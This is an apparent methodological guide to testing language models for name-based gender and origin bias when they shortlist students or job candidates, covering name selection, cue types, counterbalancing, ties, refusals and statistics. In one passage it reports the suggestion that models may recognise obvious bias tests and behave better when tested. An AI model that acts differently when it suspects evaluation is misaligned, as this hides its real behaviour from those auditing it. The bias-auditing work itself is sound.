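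A designer can also change how many candidates come from each group. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) describes a generator that can do this by changing the fraction of people it samples from a group, and that has separate settings for other kinds of bias. Shrinking a group leaves a model in training with fewer examples to learn from. When a trained model is choosing from a pool, the tester can check whether a group's candidates fare differently if there are only a few of them.

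If two groups have the same grade distribution, a selector that picks the top 10% by grades alone will select about 10% of each group, regardless of the groups' sizes. But a group that makes up 5% of a 100-candidate pool has only five people, so the tester would need many pools to tell a real effect from chance.

| What the designer changes | Question it answers | What happens if the model ignores group membership |
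|---|---|---|
| Grades | Does the model follow individual grades when one group does worse on average? | It selects fewer candidates from the lower-scoring group |
| Past decisions | Does a model trained on biased decisions repeat the bias? | It selects equally qualified groups at about the same rate |
| Group proportions | Does being in a small group change a candidate's chances? | Selection rates stay about the same as the proportions change |

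Changing several of these at once would make the results hard to interpret, so it is better to start with equal groups and fair decisions, then change one thing at a time.

Biased decisions matter if a school trains a language model on its old files or includes past decisions in the request as examples. Otherwise, the relevant settings are the grades and the proportions. FairCVdb could still be useful for testing a finished model. A tester could remove the scores, ask the model for a shortlist, and compare the shortlist with the blind scores. The tester would have to tell the model how much each competency counts, because a model that gives experience more weight than languages could depart from the blind ranking for reasons unrelated to gender.

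## Signalling gender and origin through names

The model needs a sign of each candidate's group, which on a transcript is usually the name. The choice of names can change the result, even though copying a list from an earlier study takes only a few minutes.

### Choosing the names

Most name lists start from records of how many people with each name belong to each group. How well a name signals a group depends on the share of its bearers who belong to that group, which can differ a lot from the name's popularity within the group. Suppose a school district has 900 students of Spanish origin and 100 of Moroccan origin, and that 1% of the first group and 5% of the second are called Sara. The name is five times as common among the Moroccan students, but nine of the fourteen Saras are of Spanish origin. Sara would therefore be a poor signal of Moroccan origin, even though it would rank high on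 a list of popular Moroccan names.

A designer can exclude names that are weak signals by setting a threshold, for example by keeping only names with at least 90% of their bearers in one group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) instead ranks names by that share and keeps a fixed number. It combines three published lists with the share of men and women with each name in US Social Security records, and keeps the 50 names most strongly associated with each of four groups (Black men, Black women, white men and white women). A fixed number gives every group a list of the same length, but the last few names may be weak signals if a group has few distinctive ones. A threshold keeps only strong signals, but may leave some groups with very short lists.

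*Can AI Judge You?* (2026), a hiring audit, uses 400 first names, with 40 male and 40 female names for each of five groups. One model, Nemotron, gave the same surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic male names and 85 with South Asian female names. On average, though, the audited models showed little or no bias when matching résumés to a clear job description.

Transcripts also include surnames, which can make the signal stronger or less clear. *Name of Thrones* (Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo, 2025) excluded Black students because many Black Americans have surnames of European origin that are just as common among white Americans. For these students, only the first name can signal the group. In Spain, the number of surnames is also a cue, since Spaniards normally have two and many foreign nationals have one.

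The list of names also needs to be long enough. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) asked models to rate patients' pain from 0 to 10, using two names for each combination of race and sex. One small model, Gemma 3 12B, rated every other group's pain slightly higher than white men's. Almost all of the difference came from one of the two white men's names. The other groups averaged 0.13 points above Greg Baker but only 0.01 above Todd Walsh. If the study had used only Greg Baker, the model would have appeared to take everyone else's pain more seriously than white men's. The difference between the two names is small, and Young and Matthews didn't formally test it, but it shows how easily a single name could produce a false finding about a group.

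Running more prompts with the same names doesn't remove the error that comes from the choice of names. Suppose the effects of individual names within a group have a standard deviation of 2 grade points. With m names per group, the estimated difference between two groups has a standard error of at least 2 × √(2/m), however many prompts use each name. That is 2.8 points with one name per group and 0.4 points with 50.

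### What else a name suggests

*From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of models for Dutch government use, lists sixteen protected grounds that the City of Amsterdam recognises. A name can hint at six or more of them, including nationality, ethnicity, sex, age, religion and social class. Swapping one name for another may change all of these signals at once.

Class is especially hard to separate from origin. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo cite research on US schoolchildren in which a boy named Damarcus scored 1.1 percentiles lower in mathematics and reading than his brother Dwayne, but 0.75 percentiles higher than his brother Da'Quan. The researchers attributed such differences to teachers' lower expectations of children whose names suggested low status. The boys were brothers, so race can't explain the differences. In their own study, Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo took some names from national delegates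 to academic and music competitions, who tend to come from better-off families.

Age matters because names go out of fashion. Greg and Todd are plausible names for a middle-aged patient but odd for an American student who is 17 today, so names for school records should be ones that were common when the students would have been born.

A test that compares Spanish and Arabic names can't easily separate the effect of religion from that of origin. If a model selects fewer students called Mohamed, it may be reacting to their presumed origin, their presumed religion or both. The tester could add Boutros, a name used by Arabic-speaking Christians, but that would also change the student's likely country of origin from Morocco to somewhere like Lebanon or Egypt.

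The names that most clearly signal a group are often rare, and a model might treat a rare name differently from a common one whatever its origin. Using names of similar overall frequency for each group reduces this problem, although it leaves fewer names to choose from.

### Ranking students by name alone

Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo tested how much a model infers from a student's name alone. They combined 100 first names and 50 surnames for each of five origins (white, Hispanic, Chinese, Indian and Thai), which gave 5,000 full names per origin. Native speakers checked that the names were characteristic of each origin. The prompts contained no grades and asked GPT-4o-mini to predict each student's mathematics score, among other things.

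Among boys, those with Chinese names got the highest average prediction for school mathematics, at 87.8, followed by those with Indian (85.6), white (84.7), Hispanic (82.2) and Thai names (79.2). Girls' predictions were 0.6 to 2.0 points higher than those of boys with the same origin. But the model suggested slightly lower hourly pay for girls than for boys as research assistants.

They then paired white first names with the other groups' surnames. The table gives the predicted school mathematics scores before and after this change.

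| Surname | Boys: original / Western first name | Girls: original / Western first name |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1 / 84.0 | 86.8 / 87.1 |
| Indian | 83.2 / 81.7 | 86.0 / 85.3 |
| Thai | 80.8 / 81.1 | 82.5 / 84.3 |
| Hispanic | 80.8 / 80.9 | 84.3 / 84.2 |

A Western first name helped Thai girls most, with a gain of 1.8 points. Chinese girls and Thai boys gained 0.3 points, and Chinese boys lost 2.1. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo suggest that a Western name helps Asian girls avoid stereotypes such as passivity, but weakens the academic reputation that comes with a fully Chinese or Indian name. A Western first name might instead suggest that a family has lived in the United States longer, and the scores fit either explanation.

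The smaller changes are also hard to trust. White boys were 5.5 points ahead of Thai boys in the first set of predictions, but only 0.4 points ahead in the set used for this comparison (81.2 against 80.8). That shift is much larger than any effect of a Western first name. Llama 3.2 refused most of the requests, and when it answered, it ranked white names above Chinese ones.

Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo describe the low scores for Thai names as a disadvantage for Southeast Asian students. But all of the Southeast Asian names they tested were Thai, and the results might be quite different for students from elsewhere in the region. Many Filipinos, for example, have Spanish surnames.

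### Labels, clubs and awards

The designer could add a line to the transcript that gives the student's gender and nationality. The model then doesn't have to guess them, but it may refuse to choose or point out that they are irrelevant. *The Dentist is an involved parent, the bartender is not* (2025) also objects that people usually infer identity from names, customs or appearance.

Young and Matthews compared labels with names on 50 cases written by a clinician. Six differences remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons within each model. All six appeared with labels and favoured Black patients, with either a higher pain rating or more frequent offers of opioids. None remained significant after correction across all 1,386 comparisons. Young and Matthews suggest that training may have made models cautious when a prompt states someone's race, though they didn't test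 this. If so, a test with labels could partly measure that caution.

In *A Dutch Benchmark to Assess Social Bias in LLMs*, Burema, Schuth and colleagues (2026) used handwritten Dutch prompts to ask four models whether to hire someone. The prompts indicated the applicant's gender or country of origin either directly or through a first name. All four models showed some bias, and all were sensitive to how the prompt was written.

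Amsterdam's *Dutch LLM Overview* applies this benchmark to other models. In one template, an applicant with extensive experience interviews for a data scientist job, and only the nationality or name changes. The largest difference in hiring rates between nationalities was 10% for Qwen3-8B and zero for Llama-3.1-8B. These figures combine labels and names, so they don't show whether the two produce similar results.

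Even if stated nationalities and names gave different results, the reason might be that they describe different people. The overview's example nationalities are Surinamese, Moroccan and Dutch, and its example names are Avinash, Yassine and Daan. Avinash is an Indian name, and people of Indian descent are only one of several large communities in Suriname. "A Moroccan person" may suggest someone who needs a work permit, while Yassine could easily be a Dutch citizen born in Rotterdam.

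Awards and club roles signal gender and origin less directly than labels do. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, compared these signals with names on equally qualified résumés. The models could choose a candidate or abstain, and abstaining was the correct answer. With names, the models wrongly chose a candidate at similar rates for all groups, from 10% for white men to 12% for Black women. With awards and roles, the rate was 14% for white men and between 22% and 25% for the other groups.

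The results from names alone would have suggested almost equal treatment, while those from awards suggested a clear disadvantage for white men. But the awards may not have been equivalent. A Black man might be president of the "Black Men in Computer Science Association" and a white man chair of the "European Computer Science Society". The first is a familiar kind of organisation in the United States, whereas the second sounds like an ordinary professional body, or one for Europeans. Club roles in a school record would have the same problem, because clubs can suggest leadership, language skills or prestige as well as origin.

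### Do different cues give the same answer?

Tonneau and colleagues compared cues on a much larger scale, with 14.8 million prompts. Their questions covered symptoms, starting salaries and legal problems, and the right answers didn't depend on race or gender. They added a cue about the user's race or gender to each question, either a name, a label or an earlier conversation with someone from that group. They also signalled race by rewriting the questions in African American English. Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 answered with yes, no or a number.

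The researchers measured how much each cue changed the answer to each question compared with giving no cue, then correlated these changes across questions. If two cues for the same group had the same effect, the correlation would be 1. It was about 0.84 between names and labels, 0.7 between earlier conversations and other cues, and 0.49 between dialect and other cues. Different cues for the same group therefore had only partly similar effects.

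The three name lists had few names in common, but their effects correlated at 0.99. The effects of Black and white names also correlated at about 0.99, so most of the shift probably came from adding any name at all. The agreement between lists is therefore weak evidence that the models were responding to race.

The cues also led to different conclusions about bias. Tonneau and colleagues compared the answers for Black and white users in each of the nine combinations of task and model. In eight of the nine, at least two cues gave statistically clear differences in opposite directions, and the same was true for gender. A single cue pointed the opposite way from most of the others 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender. Names rarely did so and usually showed little difference between groups. With so many prompts, even very small differences could be statistically clear, so some of the reversals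 may not matter in practice. The cues also described the person asking for advice, whereas a name on a transcript describes a candidate.

To check whether the models recognised the cues, Tonneau and colleagues asked them to classify the user as Black, white or unknown. With a label, GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99% of the time. With names, it did so only 9% to 36% of the time, depending on the list of names, and Llama did so 5% to 11% of the time. Without a label, OLMo classified almost everyone as white. If OLMo treated Black and white names alike in a selection test, that would show little about how it treats students it recognises as Black.

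The race a model assigned to a user also predicted its answers better than the race the cue was meant to signal. GPT-5.2 recommended a starting salary about $1,200 higher when it classified the user as Black rather than white. But a cue can affect answers without changing the classification. OLMo never classified a user as Black because of dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other two models' answers.

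Before running the selection test, a tester should ask the model for the likely gender and origin of each name and replace the names it misreads. The tester should ask in a separate conversation, because asking during the test would draw attention to group membership. A model may answer "unknown" out of caution, so it helps to ask for its best guess too.

### From an effect of names to an effect of origin

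Suppose a model selects students with Arabic names less often than students with the same grades and Spanish names. If the tester has used enough names and counterbalanced them, the result shows that the Arabic names lower a student's chances. That is a serious problem for students with those names, whether the model is reacting to origin, religion or class.

To claim that the model disadvantages students of Moroccan origin, the tester needs to find the same effect with other cues. These could include a second list of names, Spanish first names with Moroccan surnames, a line giving the place of birth, and a carefully matched club role. If the names have an effect but the place of birth doesn't, the model may be reacting to something else in the names, or it may be more careful when the origin is explicit. If only the place of birth has an effect, the result might not apply to transcripts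 that don't state it.

Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting the result for each cue separately, along with the range. An average could be close to zero if Arabic names lowered a student's chances and an explicit mention of Morocco raised them.

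## Putting the choice to the model

Once the records have grades and names, the tester has to write a request. The tester might explain that a summer science course has five places, provide the transcripts of 40 students, and ask for the codes of the five with the strongest academic records. The wording of the request, the order of the transcripts and the required answer format can all affect which students the model picks.

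### Writing the request

An instruction to pick the "strongest" students leaves room for judgement, since a model might give more weight to mathematics or to the final year. Asking for the five students with the highest averages removes that judgement but turns the task into arithmetic.

The tester also has to decide whether the model may reason before it answers. A bare list of codes is easy to score, but a model that has to answer at once may average a dozen marks badly. In their study of pain ratings, Young and Matthews found that switching reasoning on or off moved some models' ratings by up to half a point out of 10, typically far more than changing the patient's race or sex did. The safest choice is the setting the school or employer would use.

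The tester should send some requests twice, unchanged and in separate conversations, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into the answers, but with some services they vary even when it is set to zero. Young and Matthews cite a study of six models making clinical decisions, in which 2.5% to 23.7% of pairs of identical requests led to different actions, depending on the model. If the chosen student changes in 10% of these repeats and in 11% of name swaps, most of the changes after a swap would probably have happened anyway. Those changes could still mostly favour one group, so the tester should also check which group they favour.

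### Three formats

The model can rate one candidate at a time, choose between two, or pick several from a pool. Some studies use more than one format. *FAIRE* (2025), for example, had models score résumés individually and rank them in groups of two or five.

Suppose a model in effect values two equal records at 8.7 and 8.6 out of 10, only because of the names. If it has to give whole-number ratings, both students get a 9. If it has to choose between them, the first student wins every time. If it has to draw up a shortlist from a pool where it values five other students at 9 or more, neither gets a place. The ratings and the shortlist would suggest no bias, while the paired choice would suggest an extreme one.

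| Format | What the model returns | When a slight preference for some names shows |
|---|---|---|
| Rating one candidate | A score | When it is enough to change the score |
| Choosing between two | One candidate | When the records are about equally good |
| Picking from a pool | A shortlist | When candidates are close to the cutoff |

Formats also differ in how well their results reflect qualifications. *Can AI Judge You?* compared six formats on the same résumés and found that numerical scores generally separated stronger from weaker candidates better than pass-or-fail decisions. Choices between two résumés depended on which came first.

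### Rozado's experiment

The largest contrast between formats comes from *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (Rozado, 2025), which tested 22 models on 70 professions. Thirteen of the models first wrote ten job descriptions and ten CVs without names for each profession. For each job description, Rozado drew two CVs, put a man's name on one and a woman's name on the other, and asked each model to pick the better candidate. He then swapped the names and asked again, for a total of 30,800 requests.

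The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time (odds of 1.32 to 1). All 22 models favoured women. Taken together, they also chose women more often in every profession, although the difference for carpenters was small enough to be due to chance. When Rozado also stated each candidate's gender on the CV, the share rose to 58.9%. In the journal version, *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2026), he adds that the preference tended to be stronger in professions that employ more women.

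When the same models rated the CVs one at a time from 1 to 10, the preference almost disappeared. CVs with women's names averaged 8.65 and those with men's names 8.61, and no model showed a statistically significant difference.

The order of the candidates mattered more than their gender. The models picked the first candidate 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 models picked the first more often than the second. Since women came first in half of the requests, the order and gender results together imply that the models picked the woman about 70% of the time when she came first and about 43% when she came second.

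Even labels affected the models' choices. When Rozado replaced the men's names with "Candidate A" and the women's with "Candidate B", the models chose A 52.3% of the time. The gender difference disappeared when he gave each label to men and women equally often. A tester can avoid this problem by giving students new random codes for every run.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the direction of the preference may not hold for current ones. The CVs in each pair were also similar in quality, so names could matter more than they would in an ordinary pool of applicants.

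Asking a model for something other than a choice can reverse the result. GPT-4o-mini was among the models that favoured women in Rozado's test. But when Keita and colleagues had it estimate salaries for candidates one at a time, its estimates were on average $899 higher for the male version of a résumé. The two versions also differed in some descriptive words, which explains part of the gap. A salary estimate is also partly a prediction of what employers pay, so a model could predict higher pay for men and still choose women when asked whom to hire.

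### Counterbalancing two names, two records and two positions

A request with two candidates includes a girl's name, a boy's name, and two records. Each name can go with either record, and either student can come first, which gives four possible requests.

Suppose a model in effect adds 4 points for appearing first in the request, 2 points for having record X rather than record Y, and 1 point for having the girl's name. The table shows the girl's lead over the boy in each request.

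| Listed first | Listed second | Girl's lead | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girl, record X | Boy, record Y | 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 | Girl |
| Girl, record Y | Boy, record X | 1 − 2 + 4 = 3 | Girl |
| Boy, record X | Girl, record Y | 1 − 2 − 4 = −5 | Boy |
| Boy, record Y | Girl, record X | 1 + 2 − 4 = −1 | Boy |

The average lead over all four requests is 1 point, which is the effect of the name. If the tester always lists the girl first, the average is 5, because it also includes the effect of position. If the girl always has record X, the average is 3, because it also includes the effect of the record.

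Swapping only the names, as Rozado did, gives the requests in the first and third rows. Their average is also 1, so two requests are enough to isolate the effect of the name. But record X comes first in both, so the tester can't tell from them whether the model tends to pick that record or whichever record comes first. That requires the other two requests or a large number of randomly chosen pairs.

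The last column shows a limit of counterbalancing. The model chooses the girl twice and the boy twice, so the choices look fair even though her name is worth a point. The effect of position is too strong for the name to change any decision. In practice, some randomness would fairly often change the close decision in the last row in the girl's favor, so she would win slightly more than half the time. A tester who gets an even split should still check how often the model picks whoever comes first.

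*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) randomized the order, which takes half as many requests but balances positions only on average. A pool of 40 has too many possible orders to try them all, so the practical solution is to shuffle the transcripts for every run and reassign the names across the records.

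### Does the format reverse the bias?

Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, proposed that differences in format explain why studies of bias disagree. He gave 14 models requests for financial help that differed in the applicant's name and circumstances. When the models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, Asian applicants scored 0.05 points higher than white applicants and Black applicants 0.09 points higher. When the models ranked several requests together, Asian applicants placed 0.067 positions lower than white applicants, and Black applicants placed about the same as white applicants. These effects are tiny, but the one for Asian applicants changed direction between formats.

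In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether this also happens elsewhere, using five newer models and profiles of job applicants, loan applicants and emergency patients. They specified their main test before collecting data. The models rated each profile from 1 to 5, made a yes or no decision, and ranked profiles in groups of four, with ties allowed. For each of these three formats in each of the three fields, the study compared women with men, and each of three racial groups with white people, making 36 comparisons in total.

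None of the 36 differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and the reversal didn't appear. In hiring, Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher, about half Lukk's figure. A larger sample of hiring rankings was precise enough to rule out a penalty for Black applicants as large as the one Lukk found for Asian applicants, but the rankings for loans and emergency patients were not.

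Vohra and Ravikiran also checked what their method could detect by planting differences in the rankings. They measured a planted difference of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but they could not reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero, so they could have missed small biases.

The first candidate in a list gained 0.11 positions. In standard deviations, this was about twice the largest demographic effect on the rankings, although the two estimates were too imprecise to show that list position mattered more. The effect that rivalled demographic bias was list position, but Young and Matthews cite the study as showing that it was the difference between rating and ranking.

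One of their own checks first gave a misleading result. When they reworded the instructions, the models seemed to become biased against Black applicants. But the schedule for this check had assigned Black names to weaker applications, which had an average rating of 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with white names. When they compared names on the same applications, the effect of the new wording almost disappeared. A pool test could easily go wrong in the same way if the tester reused only some of the records.

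### What to do with ties and refusals

When applications were identical except for the race suggested by the name, the models in this study ranked them equally in every group. Lukk found a similar pattern when he asked models to divide $10,000 among applicants whose requests differed only by race. The typical model split the money equally every time. When the requests also differed in other ways, it split the money equally only 2% of the time, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121.

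Lukk suggests that models may recognise an obvious bias test and behave well. But Vohra and Ravikiran's models also gave tied ranks within every group whose members differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so they may simply have ranked equal applications equally. In either case, identical transcripts are a poor choice for a test that allows ties. The test can instead give two students the same average but different marks in each subject, with counterbalancing to cancel out any preference for one set of marks.

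Researchers disagree about whether to allow ties. Vohra and Ravikiran argue that forbidding them forces an arbitrary answer that depends on position, whereas Rozado argues that a forced comparison reveals biases that don't show up in separate ratings. A course with five places can't admit two students who tie for fifth, so a forced choice is realistic near the cutoff. Running both versions would be sensible, because a preference that disappears when the model may declare a tie is probably weak.

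Dropping ties can change the result. Suppose a model compares 1,000 pairs of one girl and one boy, declaring 800 ties and picking the girl 120 times and the boy 80 times. Girls win 60% of the time if ties are dropped, but 52% if each tie counts as half a win for each student. The first figure shows how often the model favors girls when it makes a choice, and the second describes students' overall chances. A report should give both figures and the number of ties.

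Refusals are more dangerous because they may depend on who would lose. Imagine 100 pairs of equal students, one with a Spanish name and one with an Arabic name. A model would pick each group 50 times if it always answered, but it refuses in 20 of the 50 cases where it would have rejected the student with the Arabic name. Dropping the refusals leaves 80 choices, and students with Arabic names win 50 of those, or 62.5%, even though the model picked no more of these students than it would have without refusing.

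Rozado dropped 110 answers in which a model refused or gave a name that didn't match either candidate. Even if the model had chosen the man in all 110, women would still have been chosen 56.7% of the time. The tester can do the same calculation for any study, and should count refusals separately for each group. It's also best to decide in advance whether to handle a refusal by retrying, giving no one the place, or having a human decide.

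### When the model simply sorts the grades

A capable model can calculate and sort averages when it has to find the highest ones. A preference worth one point wouldn't change a shortlist of five if the fifth- and sixth-best students had averages of 88 and 83, but it could if they had 85.2 and 85.0. A tester who uses only large gaps will therefore learn that the model can follow an instruction, but little about its preferences.

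How reliably a model sorts depends on its settings. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. The questions came in sets of four close variants, and a model's reliability score was its chance of answering all four correctly in four attempts each. On mathematical and procedural questions, which included sorting, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% with its highest reasoning setting and 57.2% with a low one. A school that uses a low setting to save money may therefore get more mistakes, and names would probably have more chance to affect who is selected.

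Printing the average on the transcript would make the task easier still. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating in each case, and the models copied it in 60% to 100% of their answers. The researchers removed the rating because a model that copies it isn't making a judgement.

The best pools have several students with nearly equal grades around the cutoff, with names assigned so that each group has the higher grade equally often. Arithmetic errors and list order also affect the choice more when grades are close, so these pools need more runs than pools with clear gaps.

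### Transcripts as images

The MERIT generator produces pictures of transcripts, so a model has to read the grades correctly before it can compare them. In a pool of 40 students with 12 marks each, it has to read 480 marks. Even if it reads each mark with 99.9% accuracy, the chance of at least one error is about 38%. Reading an 80 as a 30 would lower a student's average by more than four points.

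Kelly and colleagues attributed 73% of wrong answers in their test to errors in visual perception. Their nine best models had reliability scores of 83% to 97% on text-only questions, but 64% to 89% on questions with images. More reasoning helped much less with images than with text, so a tester can't rely on it to correct misread grades. These figures probably overstate the risk for clean, typed transcripts, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and many of the visual errors involved counting objects or judging directions.

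Reading errors look like bias if they affect one group more than the other. This could happen if longer names disrupt the layout, or if one group's schools use a template that is harder to read. Errors that affect both groups equally can also look like bias. In the earlier example, two groups had mean grades of 70 and 65, and the cutoff was 80. If the groups are equally large and the number of places stays the same, random reading errors with a standard deviation of 5 points on each student's average would lower the first group's selection rate from 15.9% to 15.4% and raise the second's from 6.7% to 7.1%. The model would seem to favour the lower-scoring group slightly, but only because random errors make selection depend less on grades.

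Plain text avoids these problems. If the school will use images, the tester can run the same pools as both text and images, and ask the model in a separate conversation to copy out the marks from each page. Comparing its copy with the generator's records shows how often it misreads a grade. Changing only the name on a page shows whether the name affects the reading.

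## Separating the effect of grades from the effect of names

When the groups in a pool differ in their grades, the tester has to work out how much of the difference in their selection rates comes from grades before attributing any of it to names.

### Why raw selection rates mislead

In MERIT's Spanish schools, girls with Spanish names have a mean grade of 6.57 out of 10 and girls with Arabic names have a mean of 5.58, with a standard deviation of 1.41. If students' averages vary as much as single grades do, a grade-only selector with a cutoff of 8 would take about 15.6% of the girls with Spanish names and 4.4% of those with Arabic names. The ratio of these rates is 0.28, far below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, even though the selector never uses names.

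The ratio also depends heavily on the cutoff.

| Cutoff | Spanish names selected | Arabic names selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97% | 87% | 0.90 |
| 6 | 66% | 38% | 0.58 |
| 8 | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.28 |
| 9 | 4.3% | 0.8% | 0.18 |

The same selector passes the four-fifths rule at a school with places for nearly everyone and fails it badly at a competitive one.

If the selection rates were equal at 15.6%, the model would not be choosing by grades alone. It might be applying a cutoff of about 7 to the girls with Arabic names.

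In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas from 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants got a 5 more often than white applicants did, but white applicants got a 4 or higher more often. The researchers couldn't tell from these rates whether the model was biased or the groups' qualifications differed. New York City nevertheless requires employers that use hiring software like this to publish the ratios between groups' rates.

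### Comparing the shortlist with the grade-only selector's

Suppose 50 girls with Spanish names and 50 with Arabic names are competing for ten places. On average, the grade-only selector would choose about eight girls with Spanish names and two with Arabic names. If the model's lists average nine and one, girls with Arabic names are losing places they would have received on grades alone.

The comparison should use the actual selections. In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024) had ten fairly small models score résumés, then gave the places to the highest scorers. The gap between two groups' average scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with the gap in their selection rates. A measure based on how often a candidate from one group outscored a candidate from the other had a correlation of 0.86. In a pool with a grade gap, that measure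 should also be compared with the value a grade-only selector would produce. The girl with the Spanish name has the higher grade in 69% of mixed pairs and the lower grade in 31%, so that value would be 0.38, where zero means no difference.

A model can match the grade-only selector's totals and still be biased by names, because random errors can hide the bias. As with misread transcripts, errors make selection depend less on grades, which helps the lower-scoring group. Suppose a model misjudges each student's average by a random amount with a standard deviation of one point, and takes 0.22 points off the average of every girl with an Arabic name. In the example pool, the errors and the penalty cancel out, and the selection rates are again 15.6% and 4.4%.

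Cyberey and colleagues also compare the share of each group's qualified candidates who get in, but this doesn't completely solve the problem. Among the girls with grades of 8 or above, those with Spanish names average 8.74 and those with Arabic names 8.58. The girls with Arabic names are closer to the cutoff, so random errors would exclude a larger share of them. The tester needs to compare students with the same grades.

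### Measuring the name effect in grade points

A regression can make that comparison using every student in the pool. The usual choice is a logistic regression, which works with log-odds. The odds of selection are the chance of getting in divided by the chance of not getting in, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. The tester fits this formula:

log-odds of selection = a + b × grade + c × group

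Here group is 1 for a student with an Arabic name and 0 for one with a Spanish name. The effect of one extra grade point is b, and the effect of the name when grades are equal is c. Dividing c by b gives the name effect in grade points.

Suppose b = 2 and c = −0.5. The name effect is −0.5/2 = −0.25, so a student with an Arabic name needs a grade a quarter of a point higher than a student with a Spanish name to have the same chance of selection. If a = −16, a student with a Spanish name and a grade of 8 has a 50% chance. A student with an Arabic name has a 38% chance at the same grade and needs an 8.25 to reach 50%. At a grade of 9.5, the chances are 95% with a Spanish name and 92% with an Arabic name. The penalty is a quarter of a point at every grade, but it changes far more decisions where the chance of selection is near 50%.

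This method also deals with the random errors in the last example. The errors make b smaller, but they affect both groups equally at any given grade, so the regression would still estimate the penalty at 0.22 points.

The effects of grades and names can be separated only if the two groups' grades overlap. If every student with a Spanish name had at least 8 and every student with an Arabic name had at most 7, a preference for high grades and a preference for Spanish names would produce the same shortlist, and no calculation could tell them apart. A pool can come close to this by accident. If the generator draws every subject grade separately, the standard deviation of students' averages falls to 0.41. With ten places and 50 girls per group, only about one girl with an Arabic name would then reach the cutoff in every 40 pools, compared with about two in each pool when the standard deviation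 is 1.41.

The cutoff varies from pool to pool, so the tester should let a vary too. Students in the same pool compete for the same places, so their results aren't independent, and the margin of error should be based on variation between whole pools. If the model follows the grades perfectly, b has no finite value and the calculation fails, but the tester can still set a limit on the name effect. For example, if students with Arabic names and 8.10 always beat students with Spanish names and 8.05, any penalty for Arabic names must be smaller than 0.05 points.

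The formula also assumes that an extra grade point helps both groups equally. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, found a case where this kind of assumption fails. They combined skills, experience, pay, reputation and names in every possible way to make 10,800 freelancer profiles, so no group was better qualified than another. Gemini 2.0 Flash then rated how likely a client would be to hire each freelancer for each of 16 projects.

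A simple weighted sum of the attributes explained 90% of the variation in the ratings. Names made little difference on average, but qualifications counted more for some groups than for others. A tester can check for this by adding a term for grade multiplied by group.

### Swapping names on the same records

With a name swap, the tester doesn't have to assume how the model combines grades. The tester has the model select from a pool of students, changes the name of one student near the cutoff from Spanish to Arabic, and runs the selection again. If the student loses the place more often after such changes than when the same pool is rerun unchanged, the name is responsible.

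Gaebler and colleagues used swaps to resolve their ambiguous result. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, changing names, pronouns and a few other details. The ratings still differed between versions, so applicants' qualifications couldn't explain the whole pattern.

They also point out that a model that ignores names could still infer someone's group from the rest of the application, as with FairCVdb's biographies. Synthetic transcripts make this easier to prevent, because the designer can give every group the same schools and subjects.

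When the model makes a yes or no decision about each version, only pairs with different decisions show which name it favours. McNemar's test uses just these pairs. If m pairs favour one group and n favour the other, the test statistic is:

(|m − n| − 1)² / (m + n)

A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if names made no difference. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model that Gao and colleagues tested, the two decisions differed in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. The decision was yes for the white name in 953 of these and for the Black name in 443, which gives a value of about 186. This is extremely strong evidence that names had an effect, although they changed the decision in less than 6% of pairs.

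If employers in an audit treat most pairs of applicants equally, that is relevant to how often race changes the result, but it doesn't show that race has no effect. In the Washington audit discussed in Heckman's *Detecting Discrimination* (1998), 181 of 241 pairs were treated equally. A table in Heckman's slides shows that in the other 60 pairs, only the white applicant got the job in 46 and only the Black applicant in 14. McNemar's test gives a statistic of 16, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. Heckman, however, concluded that audits of employers offered little evidence of discrimination in the labour market.

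### How many choices the test needs

Suppose a model in a paired test really chooses one group 52% of the time instead of 50%. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting this, known as 80% power, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no preference. The number of choices needed is:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.52 × 0.48)) / 0.02]² ≈ 4,900

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. The 0.02 is the difference between 52% and 50%. Detecting a small preference takes far more data than detecting a large one.

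| True share for the favoured group | Independent choices needed |
|---|---|
| 51% | about 19,600 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 190 |

The choices have to be independent, but choices from repeated requests with the same records are not. If the tester uses each pair of records ten times and the results for the same pair have a correlation of 0.1, the number of choices needed rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 9,300. Gao and colleagues had four pairs for each job advertisement, so they calculated their margins of error by repeatedly resampling whole advertisements instead of single pairs. Reusing a few names also makes the choices less independent.

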